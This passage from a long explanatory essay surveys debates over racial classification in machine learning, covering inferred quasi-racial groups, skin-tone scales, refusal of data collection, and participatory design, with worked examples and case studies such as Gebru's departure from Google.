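The correction would not reach the 40 Black residents with lighter skin and higher incomes, even though they are just as segregated as the people it does reach, with 80% of them living in South. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would include them, because African ancestry alone would then be enough, but that would bring back the one-drop rule of the 1930 census. The result also depends on which facts the designer records. If ten were about income and one about skin, the algorithm could easily end up sorting people by class.

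Unlike a fixed list of races, the method could find whichever groups live apart in Brussels or São Paulo without importing American categories, and update them as people move. It could also reveal a segregated group that no census names. In *Understanding Race with AI*, a Public Books essay for general readers, Benthall and Haynes also hope groups that change with the facts would make policies such as affirmative action less divisive.

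### Friendships instead of streets

Benthall and Haynes suggest a similar procedure for social networks. The algorithm adds together the data for the two people in each connected pair and looks for the combination of traits that varies most across pairs. If friends tend to share a trait, then in most pairs both people or neither will have it, so the totals vary more than they would if people chose friends at random.

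To measure how segregated the resulting groups are, they use the assortativity coefficient:

r = (Σᵢ eᵢᵢ − Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ)

The first sum is the share of connections that fall within a group, and Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ is the share expected by chance. If 80% of friendships are within groups and chance would produce 50%, r = (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means nobody has a friend in another group.

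As sketched, the network method could rank an irrelevant trait above the complete isolation of a small minority, because traits differ in variance. If half the population has a trait that plays no part in friendship, the number of people in a pair of friends who have it has a variance of 0.5. If 10% have a trait and befriend only each other, the variance is 0.36. Rescaling every trait to the same variance beforehand would fix this.

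Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested their method when they proposed it in 2019. They suggest checking whether the inferred groups match the races that people report, but this check requires the racial labels that the method is meant to replace. A mismatch could mean that the system is failing to address racial inequality, or that it has detected a form of discrimination nobody had recognised. It would be hard to tell which without independent evidence of discrimination.

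The data for these measures could be harder to justify than a race column. The Public Books essay suggests reading facial features from driving-licence photographs and taking ancestry from genealogical databases, with regular updates, and accepts that someone could misuse this information. Anyone who held it could work out most people's race, so leaving out the word "race" would protect nobody in a case like that of the Dutch population registers.

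### Would people still see races?

Hanna and colleagues agree with much of Benthall and Haynes's criticism of racial data, and they like that the method fits its measure to a particular inequality. But they reject the solution, arguing that measuring something else avoids the problem because people still sort one another by race. In the invented town, a landlord who dislikes Black tenants may turn away the 40 Black residents whom the algorithm left out.

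They also point out that race matters in settings other than housing, and that groups defined by residential segregation may not suit research on courts, schools or employers. The network method partly answers this, because a designer could use connections between classmates or co-workers. But the groups would then differ from one setting to another. Someone might belong to the disadvantaged group at work but not at school, which would make it hard to see how disadvantages accumulate.

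Finally, they expect people to interpret race-like groups as races. Genetics researchers warn against treating genetic ancestry as race, but customers of ancestry-testing companies do it anyway. Benthall and Haynes do little to discourage this when they call their groups "quasi-racial categories" in the Public Books essay. The comparison with ancestry tests is imperfect, since a lender's customers would probably never see the variable. But the lender's engineers would see it, and Benthall and Haynes want those engineers to stop treating race as natural.

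Some companies already routinely infer which groups people belong to, but they usually use the official groups. The LinkedIn system that Osoba and colleagues describe starts from census labels, so it can't discover a group that the census doesn't list.

### From race to skin tone

Researchers who test cameras and image software often use skin tone as a simpler substitute for race. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of image generators, notes that several researchers prefer it because studies define racial categories inconsistently.

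Buolamwini and Gebru used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to predict how a patient's skin would react to ultraviolet treatment. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, explain that the scale was based on hair, eyes and history of sunburn as well as skin. It began with four types, and its designers later added two to cover people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. Critics still find it skewed towards lighter skin.

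The sociologist Ellis Monk, who worked on that paper, designed a ten-tone replacement, the Monk Skin Tone scale. Ten tones is a compromise, because the 36 shades on an older chart may be too many for people to tell apart reliably.

To test the Monk scale, the researchers photographed 19 people in different poses and lighting, and Monk chose the correct tone for each person. They showed the pictures to five professional photographers in India and five in the United States. Photographers in the same country rated consistently, but the two groups differed significantly on three images. On two of these, the Indian photographers tended to choose lighter tones (3 to 5) than the Americans (5 to 7). Testing so many images separately would produce a difference or two by chance, but the researchers also found systematic regional differences in a larger study of paid annotators in five regions. They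 recommend using annotators from several places and collecting more ratings of each image.

*FACET* (2023), a test set for vision software, includes three people's ratings of each pictured person's perceived skin tone. Raters could pick several tones to record their uncertainty. The paper warns that perceived skin tone is not a proxy for race and that nobody should use it as one.

Perceived race can also influence skin-tone ratings. In *Skin Deep* (2023), annotators agreed more when they saw a whole face than when they saw only a patch of skin. The researchers suggest that a face gives annotators more context, but that context may include what they believe about the person's race. Psychologists have found that people see an average Black face as darker than an average white face even when an image editor has made the two equally bright. In the doctoral thesis *Faces in the Machine*, Doh showed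 the same pair of faces ten times each to two AI models. Google's Gemini 2.0 judged one face darker every time, and ChatGPT did so eight times. Replacing racial labels with skin-tone ratings may therefore bring some racial perception back in.

Instruments avoid this bias. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, 2024) compared both scales with readings from a colorimeter, a device that measures colour, and developed a new scale that people used more consistently and accurately. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) treats skin tone as a continuous measurement, because preset bands can hide unequal treatment within a band. One popular face dataset has only two bands, "pale" and "not pale". But colorimeters can't measure skin in photographs already on the web, and the pixels in those photographs depend on the camera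 and the light. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) describes classifying skin tone in everyday photographs as an unsolved problem and offers a large labelled dataset for it.

### What skin tone misses

Even an accurate measure of skin tone would be a poor measure of race. In the US government's 2019 test of face recognition, many algorithms falsely matched Asian faces far more often than white ones. An auditor who grouped those photographs by skin tone would put many East Asian faces in the same band as European ones, and the band's average would understate the false match rate for East Asian faces.

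Doh reports that researchers who labelled faces for eyelid type, nose shape, lip shape and hair, as well as skin, found face recognition less accurate for people with wider noses or monolid eyes. The effects compounded when someone had several of these features. Skin tone doesn't help with software that reads names, addresses or dialect. It also came last in Howell and Emerson's comparison of racial measures, which is a reason not to use it for lending.

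Skin tone is a good measure for testing whether a camera works on dark skin, but it is a risky one for testing whether a system discriminates by race.

### American labels in Europe

Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning researchers should largely stop using racial categories. They object that the categories are American, fit Europe poorly and leave out people of mixed race.

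Doh's thesis reviews 78 papers on fairness and bias from two leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of the 45 that explicitly discussed fairness between groups, 29 used race, and all 29 took their racial categories from existing datasets. Nine papers used the COMPAS records, which come from one Florida county. Of eight popular datasets in the thesis, seven follow the US census categories, and the eighth, on law students, adds "Mexican American" and "Puerto Rican".

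American racial categories are a reasonable choice for studying Florida defendants but are harder to defend for a worldwide collection of faces or a European hiring system. Many European countries, like France, avoid recording race and rely on indirect indicators such as nationality or language spoken at home. Romani people face widespread discrimination in Europe, but the American categories do not list them separately.

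Doh identifies five ways to classify someone with, say, one Black and one Asian parent. A dataset can:

- make them choose one race
- put them in a single "mixed" category
- put them under "other"
- create a category for every combination, which for the seven groups of the 2024 federal standard would mean 127 categories
- let them have several labels

Doh accepts that the last option reflects mixed-race identities best, but says that the data are scarce and that most fairness methods can't handle overlapping groups. That is a better reason to improve the methods than to abandon racial labels. An auditor can already compare the approval rate for everyone who ticked "Black", including those who also ticked "Asian", with the rate for everyone who did not tick "Black".

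### Auditing without a race column

*Position* proposes that researchers record the traits that attract discrimination in a particular setting, such as skin tone, facial features, language and nationality, rather than racial labels. They would choose these traits together with the people affected. The thesis suggests two ways to audit ordinary records on this basis.

One proposal adapts an idea from the economist Evan Rose. Suppose that 100 recruiters look at a CV with a Moroccan first name and a Flemish surname, and 60 take the applicant to be North African. Rose's "race function" would give that combination of traits a value of 60% North African, and an auditor could test whether applicants get fewer interviews as the percentage rises. This handles ambiguous cases well. But the recruiters still have to sort people into races, so the method measures observed race more finely without doing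 away with racial categories.

The other approach uses multicalibration. A lender's score is calibrated for a group if, among members given a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% do repay. Multicalibration requires this for very many overlapping groups, such as tenants under 30 who speak Arabic at home. Doh would focus on groups defined by traits that matter for discrimination.

A multicalibration test of the health-cost algorithm's predictions might well have missed the gap in health between Black and white patients, because the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. A hospital that recorded suitable traits instead of race might still have found the gap, but somebody would have had to think of those traits in advance.

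For images, the thesis suggests labelling individual facial features, or using software to change or cover one feature at a time and seeing whether the system's answer changes. IBM withdrew one such dataset, which contained detailed facial measurements, after it emerged that the photographs had come from the web without people's explicit consent. Doh also warns researchers not to treat a set of features as a stand-in for race, because defining a race by its noses and lips would revive the idea that race is biological.

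Doh accepts that racial categories are sometimes needed, and that marginalised groups may have good political reasons to organise under them. He objects mainly to categories that outsiders impose, or that researchers apply everywhere without justification. Doh also quotes the health researchers Braveman and Parker Dominguez, who warn that abandoning the term "race" has not led to routine monitoring of the groups that racism affects. If a European hospital recorded neither race nor any of the traits that Doh would use instead, nobody could repeat the American audit there.

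## The case for refusing to be classified

Auditors who use racial labels and researchers who prefer skin tone both want systems to work equally well for everyone. Some scholars and activists reject that aim for systems built to watch or punish people, because they think such systems harm a group more as they get better at recognising its members. These critics want some systems to stop, whereas a colour-blind lender leaves out race but keeps scoring everyone.

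### A more accurate face recogniser

Hassein made this argument in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), before Buolamwini and Gebru published their audit. Hassein, a software developer who wants to abolish police and prisons, accepted that face software often failed on Black faces but asked whose interests a reliable version would serve. Police face recognition databases already covered half of American adults, and Baltimore police had used the technology to identify people in the 2015 uprising over Freddie Gray's death.

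In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin grants that inclusion and accuracy are worthy goals in the abstract, but she asks what it means to be "more accurately identifiable" in an unjust society. In her view, no algorithm can detect innocence or criminality, because institutions produce both in a country that has long treated Blackness as a sign of crime.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches a year on photographs of Black people and 200 on photographs of white people, because most of their cameras are in Black neighbourhoods. The software names the right person in 70% of the searches for Black people and 95% of those for white people. The developer then adds Black faces to the training data, which raises the rate for Black people to 95%. An auditor would report that the gap had closed. Police would now correctly identify 950 Black people a year instead of 700, while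 the number of white people they correctly identify would stay at 190.

Whether that is progress depends on what the police do with the names. In 2020, Najibi described a New York police database of 42,000 supposed gang affiliates, 99% of them Black or Latino. Officers could add people to it without proving that they belonged to a gang. Better face recognition would give police more power to use such a list, but it would not make the list more accurate.

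But inaccurate software also harms Black people. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a false match and held her for 11 hours. She was eight months pregnant, and the footage showed that the suspect was not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches in the United States by March 2026.

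Hassein thought that staying hard to recognise might give Black people "some temporary advantages". It helps when the software finds nobody but not when it returns a stranger's name, and the US government's 2019 tests found that many algorithms made such false matches far more often for Black faces. Hassein also proposed forbidding police to use the technology, which would avoid both the wrongful arrests and the accurate surveillance. Some crimes that police would have solved with it would then go unsolved, though an abolitionist will weigh that less heavily than most people do.

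### The missing "no"

Hoffmann (2020), in *Terms of inclusion*, extends the argument to how the technology industry talks about ethics. Companies admit that their products have harmed people, then offer a more inclusive version as the remedy. A demand not to collect some data or build some product becomes a request for better data or a better product. Hoffmann sees a "near total absence of the word 'no'" in these discussions. She calls the effect discursive violence, meaning talk that makes people accept the conditions in which other harms occur.

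One of Hoffmann's examples is the dating app Tinder. After transgender users reported harassment, the company added more gender options and advertised the change. Hoffmann argues that this left users to manage their own safety through profiles and filters, while the company gained good publicity and more detailed data.

"Violence" is a strong word for a new menu and an advertising campaign, and Hoffmann describes her choice of examples as selective. Events also partly contradicted her argument. As she records in a note, IBM announced in 2020 that it would give up face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling it to police. Buolamwini and her colleagues had audited all three companies' systems. The companies acted during the protests over George Floyd's murder, so it is hard to know how much the audits influenced them, but the audits had given people who wanted to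 refuse the technology some of their best evidence.

### Categories, datasets and systems

Refusing a category means rejecting the label or the list of labels on offer, as Doh and colleagues do with the American racial categories. Refusing a dataset means keeping one's information out of it or withdrawing it. Refusing a system means opposing its use on anyone.

Members of the Havasupai, a Native American people in Arizona, refused to remain part of a dataset. They had given blood to university researchers in the hope of learning why diabetes had risen so sharply among them, but the researchers also used it for studies that the consent forms did not specify. In *Informed Refusal*, Benjamin (2016) describes the delegation that went to Arizona State University to retrieve the samples, wearing white lab coats, singing, praying and crying. She warns against mistaking their refusal for hostility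 to science.

J. Khadijah Abdurahman's refusal extends to the systems that use classification. Hanna and colleagues quote a 2019 post in which Abdurahman called on researchers to "viscerally reject" putting human beings in cages, rather than only contest how algorithms generate protected classes. *Calculating the Souls of Black Folk* (Abdurahman, 2021) applies this view to New York City's child welfare agency, which investigates parents suspected of abuse or neglect.

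The agency's models use about 170 facts about a family, such as the number of earlier cases and the ages of the children, to predict bad outcomes. One model predicts whether a child will be the subject of another investigation. Kroll, the consultancy that serves as the agency's outside monitor, reported that the models were meant to give families more help, not to choose children for removal.

Abdurahman replies that the help also puts families under supervision. The number of children in the city's foster care fell from nearly 50,000 in the mid-1990s to fewer than 8,000 by early 2020. But in 2019 the city investigated more than 84,000 children, removed 4% of them, and had more than 45,000 enrolled in "prevention services", which involve monitoring. A 2018 federal law offers states matching funds for such services whatever the family's income, so agencies have a reason to classify more families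 as at risk.

A more accurate model wouldn't resolve this objection, because even one that perfectly predicted the next investigation would be predicting the behaviour of neighbours, teachers and caseworkers as well as that of parents. Kroll suggested adding police and housing records. Abdurahman points out that nobody proposed adding records of police violence against Black children, or of squalid conditions in the city's family shelters, so the model could detect danger only inside the family.

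The argument is weaker on the children the agency exists to protect. The agency turned to prediction after the killing of a boy, Zymere Perkins, whose family it had investigated several times. Abdurahman notes that such deaths set off waves of removals, but does not explain how the city should find the next child in his position. Abdurahman also relies on racial categories, complaining that New York State counts Black Hispanic children only as Latino, which understates the number of Black children in care, and that no racial breakdown is available for the prevention services.

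### Six risks of collecting demographic data

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, make a more cautious case. They wrote for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies help to fund, and they accept that demographic data can expose discrimination. They describe six risks of collecting it:

- Loss of privacy. The United States detains and deports people over their immigration status. Even if a company never records that status, someone can infer it from a person's country of birth, language and contacts.
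- Misclassification. Software that guesses gender from faces often mislabels transgender and non-binary people, because it treats gender as something visible.
- Use beyond what people agreed to. The US government developed a tool called PATTERN in 2019 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020 it told the Bureau of Prisons to use the tool to choose who could move to home confinement during the pandemic.
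- Wider surveillance. Users of Grindr, a gay dating app, became much less willing to state their HIV status on it after learning that the company had shared this information with analytics firms.
- Misrepresentation of a group. The surname-and-address formula that lenders use can return only broad census categories, so a Pacific Islander community with its own difficulties disappears into a much larger Asian American group.
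- Loss of control over what counts as fair. Insurers promoted "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk, which justified charging some people more because of the group they belonged to.

Encryption reduces the risks to privacy and some kinds of misuse, but Andrus and Villeneuve point out that it does nothing about misrepresentation or loss of control. In LinkedIn's encrypted audit, for instance, the company still chooses the categories and the test of fairness.

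Most of these cases concern sensitive data that organisations gathered for reasons other than auditing fairness. In none of them did anyone use a fairness audit's records against the people in it. The cases are therefore weaker evidence against audits than against collecting data in general.

### Faces gathered in the name of fairness

IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset comes closer, because IBM made it to promote fairness. In January 2019, the year after the Gender Shades audit, the company released annotations for about a million photographs, including skin colour, estimated age and gender, and distances between facial features. The photographs came from Flickr, where their owners had posted them under licences that allowed reuse.

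That March, NBC News reported that photographers and the people in their pictures had not known about the project. Anyone who wanted a picture removed had to send IBM a link to it, but IBM had not published a list of the pictures it used. The licences gave the photographer's permission to copy an image, but not the subject's permission to measure their face. Illinois residents later sued under a state law that requires written consent for collecting such measurements.

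In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contract workers for Google had offered strangers $5 gift cards to hold a phone that scanned their faces. Google wanted the face-unlock feature on its Pixel 4 phone to work on darker skin. Some workers said managers had told them to seek out homeless people in Atlanta and to hide that the phone was recording, for instance by calling the scan a game. Google defended the aim of making the feature work for all skin tones, but suspended the scans and began an investigation.

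Face unlock compares a face with the owner's, so it isn't surveillance, and a phone that fails to recognise Black owners is a worse product for them. Someone could accept the Pixel feature and still object to how Google's contractors collected the face data. The people they approached were unlikely to buy the phone and would have found it hard to turn down $5.

Developers can avoid such methods. In 2021 Facebook released test videos of about 3,000 paid participants who had agreed to take part and stated their own age and gender. Collecting data this way can address an objection to the dataset, but not an objection to the system itself.

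Consent does not make it acceptable for police to use software that sorts people by ethnicity. The New York Times reported in 2019 that authorities in the Chinese city of Sanmenxia had used face recognition 500,000 times in a month to check whether people were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In 2020 the surveillance research firm IPVM and the Washington Post revealed that Huawei and the software company Megvii had tested an alarm for Uyghur faces in 2018. Huawei said the system had never gone beyond testing.

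Megvii also makes Face++, which improved after the Gender Shades audit. Nothing suggests that the audit helped build the alarm, but the same company could both satisfy an auditor and work on a tool for ethnic policing. A developer of such a tool would also have a use for a racially balanced dataset of labelled faces like FairFace.

### Staying out of the data

People who stay out of a dataset are still subject to the systems that others build with it. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but local and state agencies frequently left it out. Andrus and Villeneuve write that these omissions largely hid the greater vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino people until the data improved.

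When some people refuse to state their race, an audit for discrimination can also become unreliable for everyone else. Suppose that 400 Black applicants seek loans and half of them decline to state their race. The lender approves 140 of the 200 who state it, or 70%, and 80 of the 200 who do not, or 40%. If it also approves 70% of white applicants, an auditor who relies on the stated answers will find no gap, although the true rate for Black applicants is 55%. People with the most reason to expect bad treatment may be the most likely to withhold their race.

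Leaving an identity question blank also does not stop a system from inferring the answer from proxies, so one person's privacy depends on what similar people reveal. US immigration authorities bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants, including people who had shared no data.

Critics of inclusion answer that gathering more data can become a reason for delay. Benjamin argues that the search for ever more data is "a barrier to acting on what we already know". Critics also answer that a banned system needs no audit. Andrus and Villeneuve make the related argument that when a system's greatest harm comes from using it at all, collecting demographic data for it will probably do more harm than good, because it directs attention to a bias that looks fixable.

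Both answers are persuasive for the Uyghur alarm and at least arguable for police face recognition. They are much weaker for lending or medicine, where few people want the system to stop. Black patients benefited from the audit of the health-cost algorithm, and keeping race out of their hospital records would have hurt them.

### Who is able to refuse

Benjamin observes that people can refuse only what someone offers them, and that poor and minority groups often face neglect and intrusive study at the same time. At an American sickle cell clinic, she met Sethe Hart, who had turned down every study proposed for her granddaughter. Hart kept coming to the clinic for ordinary care, so she could refuse research without losing treatment.

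Asylum seekers in Britain had no such security. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began a pilot scheme that used DNA and isotope tests to check where asylum seekers came from, including those who said they were Somali. Scientists objected that genes do not reveal nationality. Asylum seekers who refused risked deportation, and Benjamin could report only objections that others made on their behalf. She concludes that institutions should build in the right to refuse, instead of leaving vulnerable people to challenge officials alone.

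Even a formal right to refuse can be hard to use. US airport security policy lets travellers decline a face scan, but the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, found early signs that staff were not following the policy and that travellers might feel coerced. People could not decline a scan by Mobile Fortify, the face recognition app that immigration agents use on the street, according to a Homeland Security document that 404 Media published in 2025.

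Some mothers in New York, as Abdurahman mentions, refuse to open the door to caseworkers who have no warrant. They have no similar power over their files. The state keeps confirmed reports of mistreatment until ten years after the youngest child named in them turns 18, and parents could not withdraw records that were used to train the city's model.

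## The case for giving classified communities a say

New York City did not need parents' agreement to build its child welfare model. Supporters of participation want the people a system affects, or scholars from their communities, to help decide what it records, how it labels people and what it is for.

Supporters make two claims, which *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) calls instrumental and normative. The instrumental claim is that participation produces better systems, often because people know things about their own lives that designers do not. The normative claim is that people have a right to help make decisions that affect them, whether or not the result is better. Fassbender and Henderson (2024) reviewed the reasons given for involving people in data projects and sorted them into values, effectiveness and efficiency. Effectiveness and efficiency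 are instrumental reasons, and a company can accept both without giving up any power.

A designer who only needs people's knowledge can interview them and then decide alone. If the people being classified have a right to decide, they must be able to overrule the designer, even when the designer thinks they are wrong. That raises the question of who holds the right, since a racial category has no defined group of people entitled to vote on its behalf.

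Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when unions and researchers tried to give workers some control over the computers entering their workplaces. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) recounts how large American companies adopted the methods to make better office products at lower cost. It also describes a worse precedent from the 1920s, when British officials ruled African colonies through local chiefs, which let them present colonial orders as local ones. Sherry Arnstein, writing about American cities in 1969, ranked forms of participation on a ladder by how much power they gave citizens. She called participation without any shift in power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

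### One hospital form

Suppose a California hospital system is choosing ethnic labels for its patient form and starts with the seven federal categories. Some of its patients are Mixtec, an Indigenous people of southern Mexico, and most of them tick "Hispanic or Latino". Staff therefore book Spanish interpreters for them, although some speak little Spanish. The hospital can't find the mistake in its records, because they don't distinguish these patients from other Latinos.

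Mixtec patients could point out that their language has varieties whose speakers often can't understand one another, so a box marked "Mixtec" would not tell staff which interpreter to call. Some would prefer their people's own name, Ñuu Savi. Others would not want any label that made them easier for immigration officers to find.

The hospital could involve them in four ways. In a consultation, it would show patients two drafts of the form and ask which they preferred. The White House budget office did something similar when it revised the federal categories, inviting comments and then making the decision itself. In co-design, six Mixtec patients might meet records staff over several months and replace the ethnic label with a question about language and home town. Under community ownership, a Mixtec association would hold the detailed answers and license the hospital to use them for booking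 interpreters. Fourth, the hospital could hire a Mixtec epidemiologist or adopt a standard she had helped write.

| Form | What Mixtec people could change | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | How popular each draft appears to be | Hospital staff, without giving a reason |
| Co-design | The questions and their wording | The hospital's board |
| Community ownership | Who uses the answers, and for what | The hospital, by dropping the question |
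| Scholars as authors or staff | The evidence and advice behind the form | The scholar's managers or editors |

Consultation would be enough to fix the interpreter problem if the hospital asked an open question, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks Mixtec patients should decide whether the hospital keeps a list of them. Only community ownership comes close to giving them that decision, and even then the association could not make the hospital pay for interpreters.

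The timing of participation matters as well as its form. If the hospital had already bought software that accepted only seven codes, the co-design group could not add an eighth. *The urban right to AI* (2026) reports that people tend to find participation tokenistic when it starts after the objectives and datasets are fixed.

### African languages and Māori speech

Masakhane is a volunteer network that builds language technology for African languages, which researchers and companies had largely neglected. By 2022 it had more than 400 participants in over 20 countries. Birhane and colleagues describe how anyone could join, move between translating, building models and judging the results, and vote on meeting agendas. One project produced 46 benchmarks for comparing translation systems, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English.

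Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, went further in controlling what its community produced. Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, te reo Māori, enough to build tools such as speech recognition and spell-checkers. The community then kept the recordings from companies and set up protocols for Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should govern data about themselves. It argued that sharing the recordings would let people with no connection to the language shape its future. Any technology built from them had to be made by Māori and benefit Māori directly.

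Masakhane and Te Hiku reached nearly opposite decisions about openness. Masakhane published its results so that others could build on them, but Birhane and colleagues warn that companies may use such work to improve their products without supporting the people who did it. Te Hiku avoided that risk but gave up some of the help that outsiders might have offered. Someone who cares mainly about better language tools could ask which policy produces more of them, but according to the normative claim, what matters is that each community was able to choose.

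Te Hiku controls its own Māori recordings but not every recording of the language. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recogniser it released in 2022, partly on Māori speech gathered from the web. A company can model a language even when its speakers have refused to supply data, much as immigration authorities can model people who shared none.

### The CARE principles

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of researchers and advocates, published a general version of these ideas in 2019. Its CARE principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote them in response to FAIR, an earlier set of principles under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A file of tribal health records could meet every FAIR principle even if any researcher could download it against the tribe's wishes.

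For the hospital form, collective benefit would mean that the answers led to something Mixtec patients wanted, such as interpreters. Authority to control would let their own institutions decide who used the answers. Responsibility would require the hospital to show how it was using the answers. Ethics would require it to assess possible harms, including those from later uses, from the patients' point of view.

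These principles bind only institutions that agree to follow them. Indigenous peoples often have governments that can demand more. The Havasupai tribe, for example, had already sued Arizona State University when its delegation retrieved blood samples from the university. A Mixtec association in California would have no comparable legal standing, so its power over the hospital would depend on a contract.

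### Queer in AI

Queer in AI, a volunteer organisation of queer researchers, has mostly tried to change the institutions that produce AI research. It has run workshops at major conferences, helped queer applicants pay graduate school fees, and pressed publishers to let transgender authors correct their names on old papers. This work affects who can become a designer, which most participatory projects take as given.

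Its organisers also held a workshop on bias bounties, contests in which companies pay people who find biased behaviour in a system. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023) reports that participants went beyond suggesting improvements and questioned who owned the contests, what the rewards encouraged and whether bounties worked at all. The organisers concluded that communities should run the contests themselves. A company that asked only how to attract more queer contestants would have missed most of these criticisms.

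### Scholars as authors and employees

Several of the main papers on race in machine learning came from people trained in different disciplines. Benthall, a data scientist, wrote with Haynes, a sociologist. Hanna, also a sociologist, worked with computer scientists at Google. Such papers can change how a field describes a problem, but nobody has to act on them. Working with a company can help, as when Google adopted Ellis Monk's skin-tone scale after working with him.

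Working at a company gives a scholar access to its systems, and some firms publish criticism of their own industry. *Power to the People?* warns that companies may co-opt participation for profit, and six of the seven people who wrote it worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind. Birhane worked on it during a DeepMind internship.

Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020 showed how insecure such a post can be. Gebru, a Black computer scientist who had co-written the Gender Shades audit, co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The two had written a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the risks of large language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued, among other things, that text from the web over-represents the views of dominant groups. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it.

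According to Google, Gebru resigned. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had arrived for review a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru had asked, among other conditions, to know who had reviewed the paper, and had offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused. Google said it accepted her resignation and was ending her employment immediately because an email she had sent colleagues, which criticized the company's diversity efforts, was inconsistent with a manager's duties.

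Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her while she was on holiday. She believed the company was punishing her for the paper and for complaining about its treatment of Black women and other minority staff. Members of her team disputed the two-week rule and published internal figures suggesting that reviewers received nearly half of papers with a day's notice or less. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter.

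Both sides agree that Gebru set conditions and that Google rejected them and ended her employment immediately. They disagree about whether setting conditions amounted to resigning. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused but did not say that the company had fired her. In February 2021 Google appointed Marian Croak, a Black engineer, to lead its work on responsible AI, and dismissed Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files outside the company.

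Google's complaint that the paper lacked references may have had merit, since reviewers often ask for more. But missing references are usually a reason to revise a paper, and Google asked for a withdrawal. It also decided whether a researcher whose job was to criticise AI could publish her criticism under Google's name. The paper came out in March 2021 without Google's endorsement. Queer in AI, Black in AI and a third group that supports under-represented language researchers then stopped taking Google's money. Gebru founded an independent research institute, which Hanna later joined.

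### What participants get to decide

Delgado and colleagues looked for evidence that participation changes decisions. They analysed 80 papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design AI, and interviewed 12 of those authors.

| What the 80 projects did | Number |
|---|---|
| Let participants help to design the user interface | 80 |
| Worked with the same participants more than once | 18 |
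| Involved participants in shaping the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took their views on the model, its inputs or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Involved the community throughout the project | 3 |
| Let participants rule out AI | 0 |

The zero is partly a result of how the papers were chosen, since a team that a community had talked out of using AI would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system. The choice of papers doesn't explain the other figures as easily. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects, and one interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Interviewees blamed deadlines, funding and managers' targets more than lack of interest.

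For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations. The expected benefits of participation included rebalancing power, anticipating risks and letting the public scrutinise systems. They then surveyed 130 people who develop AI and interviewed ten, and found that companies involved outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers and complying with rules. The sample may not represent the industry, since 99 of the 130 came from a paid survey website, but the result fits what Delgado's interviewees described.

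In *RelAItionship Building* (2025), Kim, Balloli and colleagues examined how 37 projects recruited participants. Researchers usually did the recruiting and tended to choose people who would operate a system or label its data. Some projects left out people the system would affect, such as the patients of healthcare workers using a tool, because they were hard to reach. A hospital that consulted its receptionists about ethnic labels but not its patients would fit this pattern. Many papers did not report how participants were recruited.

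*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) reports more encouraging findings. Of 131 projects in a public database, communities led 39, the largest single category. Participants helped define the problem in 85 projects, but helped train models in only 16 and develop them in nine. These figures do not show that practice has improved since 2023, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. The searches were also mainly in English and German, and half the projects came from Europe and North America.

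Counting who took part does not show whether the systems got better. *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, by Magana Arango and Shilton, reviews 95 projects, which Mushkani later included, and describes the relationship between participation and trustworthiness as "complex and unproven". *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies suggesting that frontline workers can improve a system's performance and notice risks its developers missed, but adds that most participatory projects remain limited in scope.

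### Voting on donated food

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, is one of the best-documented cases of participants changing an algorithm. A charity in Pittsburgh collects surplus food and has to choose which organisation receives each donation. The researchers asked donors, volunteer drivers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff to compare pairs of possible recipients. They used each person's choices to model that person's priorities, such as distance or neighbourhood poverty. For each new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the rankings count as votes.

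A Borda count combines the models' rankings by giving more points for higher places. With three recipients, a first place might earn two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose a donor's model ranks the shelter first, then the pantry, then the school. A driver's model ranks the pantry first, then the shelter, then the school. A recipient organisation's model ranks the school first, then the shelter, then the pantry. The shelter gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points, the pantry 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the school 0 + 0 + 2 = 2, so the food goes to the shelter.

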